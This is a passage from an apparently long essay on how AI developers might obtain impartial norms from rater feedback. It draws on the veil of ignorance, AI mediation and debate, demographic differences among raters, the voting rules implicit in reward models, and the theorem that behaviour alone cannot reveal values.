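Other experiments have produced different norms. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which people behind a veil preferred a mixture of the two principles that guaranteed everyone a minimum and maximised the total above it, but they did not offer their own participants that option. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study in which 138 people voted on how to distribute rewards in a simulated society. Behind the veil, they preferred inequality that favoured the top positions. So people in impartial conditions do not reliably choose Rawls's answer or Harsanyi's, and a developer who used the veil would still influence the result by choosing the options and how to word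 them.

### What happens when the veil lifts

The simulated society also illustrates the most common objection to artificial conditions, that their effects do not last. When the researchers randomly assigned participants a status, self-interest immediately influenced their votes. Those at the top were content with the distribution they had chosen behind the veil, while those at the bottom wanted more equality. Participants' preferences shifted as their status changed over five rounds.

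Weidinger and colleagues found more stability. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged, had benefited from this, and would now lose by it. In the second study, 66% of those who had made this choice behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Most participants who had chosen the largest total and would now lose by it abandoned that choice, whether or not they had made it behind the veil.

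These figures overstate how lasting the veil's effect is, for two reasons. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping the principle. Also, people in the comparison group already knew they were in a poor field when they chose to help poor fields. Many of them presumably chose out of self-interest and would be expected to switch when their interests changed. Even so, a third of the people who chose behind the veil also switched, although the reward for switching was only hypothetical.

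A relapse may matter less in training an AI system than in politics. Citizens vote every few years, so a government needs their impartiality to last. A developer needs raters to be impartial only while they give their verdicts, and a model trained on those verdicts has no field of its own to protect. But if the developer later trains the model on ordinary comparisons, raters from A will mark down answers that treat B and C as their equals, and the model will drift back toward partiality. To prevent this, the developer could turn the veiled verdict into a written principle that takes priority over comparisons, or could hide from raters which group each person in a case belongs to. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on the veil to recommend this sort of deliberate ignorance for people, institutions and machines. Raters would still need to know facts that affect the strength of a claim,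 such as how poor someone is, and these facts can reveal the person's group.

Some people will ask why a verdict should have authority if those who gave it reject it as soon as they know who they are. One answer is that a preference that changes whenever someone's status changes is poor evidence about which distribution is fair. Marginal Revolution applies this to the poorer participants and concludes that people should suspect that the demand for equality is self-interested. But people at the bottom may also have learned something there. Someone who imagines being poor may underestimate how bad it is. Ignorance of their own position won't correct that mistake, because correcting it takes information from people who are actually poor.

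### Agreement through a mediator

Discussion is one way to get that information. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Participants try to get their views into a joint statement without having to set aside their own interests, and the procedure gives everyone's approval equal weight.

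A group of about five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members rank the leading statements themselves, write criticisms of the one that wins, and vote again on revised versions. The researchers trained both models on feedback from earlier participants. The reward model predicts each person's preferences separately, unlike an ordinary reward model, so a developer can decide openly how to combine them.

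That decision revives the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. According to a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a predecessor of the Habermas Machine could either maximise the group's combined approval or consider only the approval of the member who disagreed most. The Habermas Machine instead uses ranked voting, which avoids comparing how strongly different people feel and gives participants less reason to exaggerate.

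To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, though participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

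The effect on minorities came mainly from the criticism stage. The researchers measured where each statement fell between the majority's and minority's opinions. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statement. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statement revised after members' criticisms. The researchers suggest that the first draft appealed to the majority, the minority objected, and the revision took account of the objections. Participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time, so majority members cannot have minded the change much.

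People's own opinions moved the other way, towards the majority. The side that began as the majority gained support in 29–32% of discussions, and the minority gained in 20–26%. Overall, the gap between the two sides' shares of the group widened by about eight percentage points, but it did not change when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups may have moved towards the majority because the better-supported view usually had better arguments, or because people conformed. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when the machine's statements leaned that way, which counts against one simple form of conformity.

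None of this establishes that the statements were impartial towards anyone outside the group. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if participants' opinions are ill-informed or harmful, the machine's statement may be too. If five people from groups A and B discuss how to treat group C, no one from C is there to write criticism, and the minority gained weight through its criticism.

Discussion sometimes helps absent people anyway. The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 participants representative of the UK population. The share who agreed that the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. But support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, and the assembly heard no expert testimony. The shift on asylum may reflect better arguments or greater sympathy. It does not measure how much weight participants gave to asylum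 seekers' interests compared with their own.

Being in the group does not guarantee fair representation either. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the reward model may predict some people's preferences less accurately, particularly if they belong to under-represented groups or write in non-standard English. Everyone's predicted vote would count equally, but some of the predictions would be wrong. The essay suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

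### Debate before a biased judge

The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that people with different opinions can accept, which may not be a true one. Debate is for questions with a correct answer. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person decides who is right. This is meant to make false arguments easier to see through, because each side has a reason to expose the other's. A judge could then reach the truth without the knowledge or open mind needed to find it alone.

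Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical. Participants judged factual claims about the disease after seeing a debate or after hearing from a single AI adviser. Accuracy was about 10% higher with debate, with a gain of about 15% for people with mainstream views and 5% for sceptics.

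Debate therefore helped both groups, but most where people's existing beliefs were more likely to be right. It can reduce everyone's errors and still widen the gap between the two groups. For group C, debate would be most useful against prejudices that depend on false beliefs, such as the belief that its members feel losses less. If raters know this is untrue and still put C last, a debater has no factual mistake to correct.

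### Objections from the people a norm harms

Several philosophers have argued instead that societies mostly correct such prejudices when the people who suffer from a norm challenge it. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Elizabeth Anderson studied Britain's abolition of slavery. She argues that people with power over others easily mistake what suits them for what is right, and that they tend to preserve the mistake when they reason about morality among themselves. Petitions, protests and resistance by enslaved people could correct the mistake, because they forced others to notice claims they had been able to ignore.

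In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher proposes a procedure based on this history. He proposes that societies look for complaints from people who suffer under current arrangements, then discuss them as everyone affected would if they had the best available information and seriously tried to understand each other. He recognises that some victims do not complain because they have accepted the norm that harms them, as many women once accepted that they should not have careers. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a norm is fair.

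The rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States are a small modern example. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how, in the early 2000s, the system considered patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. People objected that this might be unfair to the elderly, to urgent cases and to some demographic groups. The process of developing a new algorithm took 20 years and included public consultation with patients, experts and advocates. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, which weighed ten factors.

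Contestation suggests another reason to recruit raters from C. When a developer only averages scores, raters from C can only offset other raters' scores. If they can object, they might also change how others judge. Suppose each group supplies a third of the raters, and those from C persuade everyone else to stop taking a point off C's benefits. Raters still add a point for their own group, but these preferences now balance, and all three groups average 5.33. If raters from C persuade only half of the others, the gap is 0.33, half of what it would be without persuasion. The standard comparison task doesn't allow for this persuasion, because raters never see one another's reasons.

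Objections can be partial too. Slave owners objected to abolition because they stood to lose by it, so a developer cannot just adopt whatever norm produces the fewest complaints. One possible test is whether someone would still press a complaint if they did not know which side they would be on. An enslaved person's complaint easily passes this test, but an owner's fails because nobody who might turn out to be enslaved would defend slavery to protect the owners' income. The test combines the two approaches by using the veil of ignorance to compare complaints impartially and relying on the people who complain for facts that a comfortable person might never have imagined.

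Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), add that humans can develop an inclusive morality when they are fairly secure, but tend to become hostile to outsiders when they perceive threats such as disease or competition for resources. On this account, a whole society can lose gains in impartiality, just as participants in an experiment can. A developer who collected judgments during an epidemic might therefore get a more partial norm than one who asked the same people a few years later.

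### Those who cannot object

Animals, infants and people not yet born cannot challenge a norm or take part in a discussion. If C consists of such beings, the developer cannot recruit raters from it. A veil of ignorance could in principle cover them, since raters can try to imagine that they might be a farm hen. But someone has to decide to include hens among the possibilities, and Rawls did not. His parties represent people with the capacity to form a plan of life and a sense of justice, which animals lack.

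Yet norms can become more impartial without objections from those they harm. Many people have come to treat animals better without hearing arguments from them. Buchanan and Powell count the recognition that animals matter morally as one of the great advances in inclusion, alongside the idea that all humans have equal basic status. They use it against theories that treat morality as only a bargain between parties who can help or harm one another, because animals have little to bargain with.

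The obvious substitute is a representative. In his later work, Rawls described the parties behind the veil as trustees, who may not sacrifice the people they represent to benefit anyone else. A developer could assign some raters, or an AI debater, to criticise each draft on C's behalf. This would at least ensure that somebody raised C's interests. However, a trustee from A or B who underestimates what C's members feel would sincerely ask for too little, and hens, unlike human clients, cannot correct or dismiss a bad representative.

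## The view that disagreement should not be settled by one impartial norm

The groups described so far want a more impartial norm but disagree about how to reach it. A fifth group doubts that goal. Some are moral philosophers who think people are often right to favour their own families, friends and projects. Others study feedback data and think raters disagree largely because their values and experiences differ. They think a developer who treats the minority's answers as errors is siding with the majority.

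### Loyalty and its limits

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings will benefit thousands, or the archbishop's chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother.

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams argued that a morality asks too much of people if it makes them justify each personal attachment from an impartial standpoint, because such attachments give them their reasons for living. He described a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that morality permits people in such situations to save their wives, he has what Williams called "one thought too many", since she might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

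In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed a permission for people to give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple. If the multiple is five, someone may spend a year on a novel that is worth 10 points to them when they could have done 50 points of good for others, but not when they could have done 60. Scheffler did not say what the multiple should be. Shelly Kagan objected that the permission, as stated, would also let people harm others for their own benefit, for example by taking 40 points from a stranger to gain 10. It therefore needs a separate rule against doing harm.

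Scheffler's prerogative allows people to favour themselves but never requires it. Duties to family are stricter. A parent who lets their own child go hungry to feed two children of strangers has wronged their child, even though more children eat.

Partialists defend only some preferences for one's own kind, since racists have such preferences too. They usually say that friendship and family life are valuable relationships that give people special reasons to help each other, and that sharing a skin colour is not such a relationship. On this view, whether raters from group A show loyalty or prejudice when they give A an extra point would depend on what sort of group A is.

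Impartialists reply that an impartial rule can permit partial acts. "Parents may put their own children first" gives every parent the same permission, and children probably do better with devoted parents than they would if all adults spread their care evenly. R. M. Hare defended loyalties in this way. Partialists answer that this makes a parent's love depend on a calculation whose result could change if institutions became better at raising children. The rule also does nothing for orphans unless somebody else has a duty to them.

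The reply is useful for interpreting feedback, even if it is wrong about why parents love their children, because it distinguishes raters who let parents in both A and B favour their own children from raters who let only parents in A do so. Both kinds of rater would approve of a mother in A helping her own son, so a developer would have to ask about a mother in B to tell them apart.

### Decisions that both sides would want to be impartial

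Williams took the drowning case from the lawyer Charles Fried, who accepted that a private person may save a loved one but added that someone in an official position, such as a ship's captain, may have to ignore personal ties. An AI system with millions of users is more like the captain, since it has no personal ties to them.

Both sides would therefore want the system to be impartial when it decides between the people it serves. Examples include ranking emergency calls, removing posts that break a website's rules, and deciding whether to answer a medical question that people of different nationalities have asked in the same words. The partialist's arguments do not apply here, because they concern relationships that the system does not have. A company's interest in its own products is not the kind of relationship those arguments concern.

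The two sides differ more when the system acts for one person. Suppose a father asks for help with his daughter's scholarship application. A partialist would say that the assistant may help without weighing the interests of the other applicants. An impartialist would agree only because a rule allowing every applicant such help seems fair, and might object if only rich families could afford the assistant. If an automated system then marks the applications, both sides would require it to mark them impartially.

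How an assistant should give advice is a harder question. If a user asks whether to pay off their brother's debts or give the money to famine relief, a partialist would want the assistant to treat the brother's claim as a reason in its own right. Godwin would want it to recommend famine relief. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a standard between these, in which the assistant promotes its user's interests and values within limits that prevent it from harming or endangering others.

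### How much raters disagree, and with whom

The objection from disagreement depends on facts about raters. Most feedback datasets leave these facts out because they do not record who gave each answer, though several newer datasets do record this.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A pool of 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, and another 123 people in the United States rated 350 more. Each conversation received at least 60 ratings, compared with the usual three to five.

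In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the conversation unsafe. At those rates, the label would depend mainly on which raters the developer hired. A majority of five White raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time, and a majority of five Black raters about 84%.

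This example is unusually striking. Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race alone, but they did find differences for some combinations of race and gender. They estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. The largest differences were between rounds of data collection.

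Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, ran a similar study of AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of nearly equal size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure for Black raters over White raters was 0.57. These figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, so raters seem to have partly anticipated each other's reactions.

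The differences on particular images are larger than these averages suggest. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. Among 450 images with possible bias or stereotypes, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. The researchers had chosen images on which earlier raters were split, so the proportion would be lower in ordinary data.

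People also differ in which chatbots they like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is chance, since random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared alongside three others.

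PRISM also provides direct evidence that the choice of raters affects who benefits. It simulated letting 100 Americans pick one model for everybody. When all 100 were White, average satisfaction across the whole population was slightly higher than when the 100 were representative, but non-White people were less satisfied.

In the largest of these studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared 28 models using 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain, and found that preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54. Much of this may be taste in style, since participants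 judged the models tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons.

Not every study finds such differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, and the traits their choices favoured were similar across all the demographic groups recorded. Even in the study of images, raters in most of the broad groups agreed with each other hardly more than they agreed with outsiders. Most of the disagreement is between individuals, so demographic groups are a rough guide to who will disagree, and a developer who hired one rater from each group would still miss most of it.

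Some disagreement is lost before rating begins because the answers raters choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason, and their choices varied widely within every country. The study also put the same questions to 21 language models. The values in the models' English answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same question, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Raters who hold those values would usually find no answer that expresses them, so their choices could not show what they want. Asking a model to write four answers with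 diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60%.

Several of these researchers conclude that developers should preserve disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; the last word is German for "end in itself") recommends recruiting raters who reflect the target population and collecting scores and written examples as well as comparisons. This is good advice when the minority knows something the majority does not, as Black raters may about references to lynching. But raters who discount group C also have a perspective, and preserving it does not help C. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to distinguish sincere differences of belief from careless answers.

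### What one reward model does with disagreement

A developer who trains an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices settles these disagreements without choosing a rule for doing so. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule the training follows. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

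A Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another option in a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two options, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. With three answers, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third.

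| Answer | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Y wins, although 60% of raters prefer X to Y and 60% prefer X to Z. Voting theorists call X a Condorcet winner because it beats every rival head-to-head. If raters always choose the answer they rank higher, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores Y about 0.3 points above X, and so predicts that X will win about 42% of its comparisons with Y instead of the actual 60%. A policy that starts at even odds and trains with a penalty weight of 0.1 would favour Y over X by about 20 to 1.

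Z affects the result even though every rater thinks Y is better than Z. If the developer compared only X and Y, X would win. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. This makes it more troubling that Zhang and colleagues found a narrow range of answers.

Y is not obviously the wrong choice. Nobody ranks Y last, while 40% of raters rank X last, so the Borda count result is a reasonable compromise. But the developer did not choose to prefer compromises to majorities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences implies some collective decision rule, whether or not anybody picked it.

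The rule does worse when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poor families. Suppose these are the benefits to each group:

| Answer | 80% of students, well-off | 20% of students, poor | Average | Lowest |
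|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves it out | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average and for the group that fares worst, but 80% of raters choose the answer that leaves it out. Comparisons record which answer each person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data, however much of it there is. They add that giving more influence to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

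Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the example with X, Y and Z, the 60% could claim that they like Y least. Their favourite, X, would then win with an average of 1.2, against 1.0 for Z and 0.8 for Y. Raters paid by the task have little reason to lie in this way, but users who care how a chatbot discusses abortion might have a reason to.

### Detecting disagreement and choosing a jury

A developer who does not know who the raters are can still find out where they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, with a wider range where raters' choices conflict. They tested it on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the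 safe one 25% of the time. Using the bottom of each answer's range as its score reduced this to 13%, and was only slightly worse at identifying helpful answers to ordinary questions.

This makes a system cautious about contested answers, but it does not say whose view should prevail. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, ask developers to decide that openly. Their method has four steps:

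1. Collect labels along with information about each person who gave them.
2. Train a model to predict how each of those people would label something new, based on the text, the person's earlier labels and the groups the person belongs to.
3. Choose a jury by saying who should fill its seats, such as six women and six men.
4. Draw many juries that fit the description, predict every juror's verdict, and report the result of the median jury, along with who dissented.

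The researchers used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity on a five-point scale. Their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that gives one answer for everybody. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries that matched the makeup of the original raters. This changed 14% of the verdicts.

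A count of changed verdicts doesn't show whether the new verdicts were better. The method also conflicts with Rawls's requirement that a judge should have nothing to gain. The researchers suggest putting more women and Black people on juries about harassment because they are common targets of it. The argument that targets know more about the harm seems strong for harassment, but it would be weaker for a dispute over money, where the people most affected on each side have an equal interest in winning. A developer also cannot seat anyone from C if nobody from C labelled the data.

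### Protecting the group that fares worst

Another method applies Rawls's maximin rule to groups of raters, protecting whichever group the system serves worst. In the version Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), the developer sorts raters into groups by their patterns of choice, fits a separate reward model to each group, and trains the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' expected scores. In the grant example, the lowest score is 4 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 1 if it does not, so the chatbot would mention it.

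However, the method needs information that comparisons do not supply. A Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so a developer could add ten points to all the poor students' scores without changing the predictions. The poor students would then score 19 and 11, the lowest scores would be 4 with the grant and 5 without it, and the chatbot would leave the grant out. To prevent this, the developer has to decide what counts as equally good service for both groups, for instance by setting each group's score for the system's current answers to zero. Doing so assumes that the current answers serve both groups equally well.

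A rule that protects the worst-served group also gives great influence to any group that is hard to please. If a few raters are unhappy unless the chatbot insults C, they are the worst-served group, and the rule would make the chatbot attend to them first.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Developers could also decide who votes, have everyone rank the same options, and apply a voting rule announced in advance. Voting would be practical if the options were whole policies or written principles instead of single answers.

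Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. In the example with X, Y and Z, X wins if people vote for their favourite or if the rule picks the Condorcet winner. Y wins under Borda count or a rule that picks the option the fewest people rank last. Each rule is impartial among voters by Gert's definition, because the result would stay the same if any two voters swapped ballots. Impartiality among raters therefore does not determine a norm, and it does not extend to people outside the group of raters.

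Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite also proved independently in the 1970s that, when three or more options can win, every voting rule that does not involve chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

The comparison with elections is limited because an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce endlessly many answers and changes as developers collect more data. Developers could avoid a single winner by giving each group or user a system trained on their own preferences. PRISM's finding that no model was the favourite of most Americans supports this approach for matters of taste. The approach works poorly when an answer affects other people, because an assistant fitted to raters from A would reproduce their low regard for C.

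### Norms negotiated for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all these methods are wrong to treat raters' preferences as the thing a system should satisfy. They point out that developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for themselves, so the raters' choices are evidence about what a good assistant would do. Combining personal preferences instead can give a bad result. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories, but this would not show that the chatbot ought to do it. The copyright holders might deserve a veto.

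Under this proposal, raters' judgments would help train each AI system to meet standards that people had negotiated for its role. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and assistants would follow standards of good assistance that leave users free to pursue different aims. People who cannot agree on how to rank every outcome may still agree on such rules. If they cannot agree on the rules either, and a system has little effect on outsiders, each side can use its own system.

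Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a political argument against a single system that impartially satisfies everyone's preferences. Companies that develop AI have to raise money and obey their own governments, so none has an incentive to build such a system. Anyone who tried would gain enormous power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect the system would end up imposing its creators' values. This is a reason to distrust a company that calls its norm impartial, but some norms may still be more impartial than others.

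The main cost of negotiation is that it can reproduce unequal power. Suppose A and C negotiate over how to share ten points of benefit from an AI system. In a standard model of bargaining by the mathematician John Nash, they agree on the division that maximises

(A's share − A's fallback) × (C's share − C's fallback)

where a side's fallback is what it gets if the talks fail. If both fallbacks are zero, each side gets five points. If A can get four points without a deal and C can get nothing, A gets seven and C gets three. Both sides gain three points from the agreement and both would sign it, but A ends up with more than twice as much because it started ahead. The wealthy men in Locke's social contract had the same advantage. In talks about AI, the companies that own the systems can usually walk away more cheaply than the people who depend on them.

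Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement is only as fair as the conditions under which people reach it. They mention two possible requirements, that everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position or that the standards have a justification nobody could reasonably reject. Either would rule out the seven-to-three split if A's head start is unfair, but the parties cannot settle whether it is unfair by bargaining, since A would use the same advantage in those talks. Somebody has to judge the starting positions without favouring A or C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow systems to follow norms that people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation, which would save time and could include people who are left out of real ones. The developer would then have to decide how much bargaining power each side has in the imagined talks.

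## Whether feedback can show which judgments are biased

Developers can subtract a bias from a reward model or recruit raters to offset it only if they know which judgments are biased. If the feedback itself contained this information, a system could learn from the same choices both what people value and where they go wrong.

The example of groups A, B and C shows why this is difficult. A rater from A chooses a benefit to A over an equal benefit to B 73% of the time. The rater may value both benefits at five points and have a bias that adds a point to A's, or may value A's benefit at six points and B's at five and have no bias. Both explanations predict 73% and agree about every other comparison between the two groups, so collecting more of these choices cannot show which is right. The difference matters because removing the extra point would give the first rater what they want but overrule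 the second.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. In their account, a *reward function* R gives the value a person places on each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns those values into conduct. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. If π is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, an explanation of their behaviour is any pair for which

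p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. This planner produces the same behaviour whatever the person values, so the behaviour cannot rule out any values. More observation would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows π perfectly.

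Some of the resulting explanations are absurd, but they fit the behaviour as well as the sensible ones do. Here are six explanations for the rater from A:

| Explanation | What the rater values | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Partial values | A's benefit at 6, B's at 5 | Tends to pick what they value more |
| Bias | Both benefits at 5 | Adds a point for their own group, then tends to pick the higher total |
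| No values | Everything at 0 | Picks A's benefit 73% of the time out of habit |
| Perfect success | Doing exactly what they in fact do | Always does what they value most |
| Perfect failure | Doing anything except what they in fact do | Always does what they value least |
| Reversed values | A's benefit at −6, B's at −5 | Tends to pick what they value less |

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some rater responses reflect a stable preference, some reflect a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference. A developer therefore cannot assume that every choice reflects either a value or a bias.

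### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Applying an explanation's planner to its values gives the behaviour and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanations that assume no values, perfect success or perfect failure each consist of such a description plus a few lines, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing the values in a sensible explanation requires only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so the reversed version is almost as simple as the original.

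A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation needs a longer program, but they do not prove it. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, although the designer would already need to know that explanation.

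Simplicity would not favour the bias explanation in the example either. It includes a bias that the partial-values explanation does without.

Comparing raters gives a developer more information. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting preference training for raters' biases, splits each rater's bias into the average for all raters and that rater's deviation from it. Suppose seven raters from A each favour A over B by one point, and three raters from B each favour B by one point. The average bias is 0.4 points towards A, and the deviations are 0.6 points towards A for the raters from A and 1.4 points towards B for the raters from B. The paper proves that a model can absorb the average bias into its scores as if it were a real feature of the answers. The deviations depend on who is rating, which the model does not see, so it cannot absorb them.

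A developer who records raters' identities can therefore discover that raters from A and B are two points apart. The records do not show where the unbiased judgment lies. It could be halfway between them, at either end or somewhere else. If all ten raters also take a point off benefits to C, the developer cannot detect that bias by comparing them, because they all share it.

### What the theorem leaves open

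Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning people's values requires a *normative assumption*, a premise about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that observing behaviour alone cannot supply it. They compare this with David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

They still hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient for the task. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

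Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. If we assume that people tend to choose what they value, we can reject the explanations with no values, perfect failure and reversed values. But to choose between partial values and bias, we also need an assumption about whether group membership should matter.

Evidence about how people reach their decisions might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens could beat. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls instead of folding, which fits either motive. She has presumably calculated that four tens are unlikely if she wants money, or decided from Bob's confident play that he has them if she wants him to win. Someone who could see the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each step meant, could tell which motive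 she had.

Watching Alice play other hands would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret those hands already use normative assumptions. A developer who asks raters to explain their choices uses such assumptions too. The explanations are useful evidence, but the developer still has to decide when to believe them.

### Observing people and testing them

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which an AI system tries to tell whether a user is biased. Their simulated users repeatedly choose between options with different, unknown success rates, and learn from the results which options are best. A biased user misperceives some of the results. The AI system sees which options the user chooses but not how they turn out.

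Suppose a user has a fixed bias that makes 40% of failures look like successes. An option that succeeds 50% of the time will seem to succeed 70% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will seem to succeed 88%. Biechy and colleagues proved that this user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed 70% and 88% of the time, if both start with the same expectations and choose in the same way. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated histories of each kind of user, with up to 800 choices in each history. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

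Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident users with this bias are that an option is good, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. They can become stuck on an inferior option forever, and in one simulation of 1,000 choices they lost 17 times as much potential reward as unbiased users. But their persistence can also reveal the bias. If the system makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias discounts the failures and sticks with it. On a scale where 100% means that the two kinds of user never behave alike, this test reached 90% separation after 16 rounds when the system also controlled the user's choices and after 27 rounds when it didn't.

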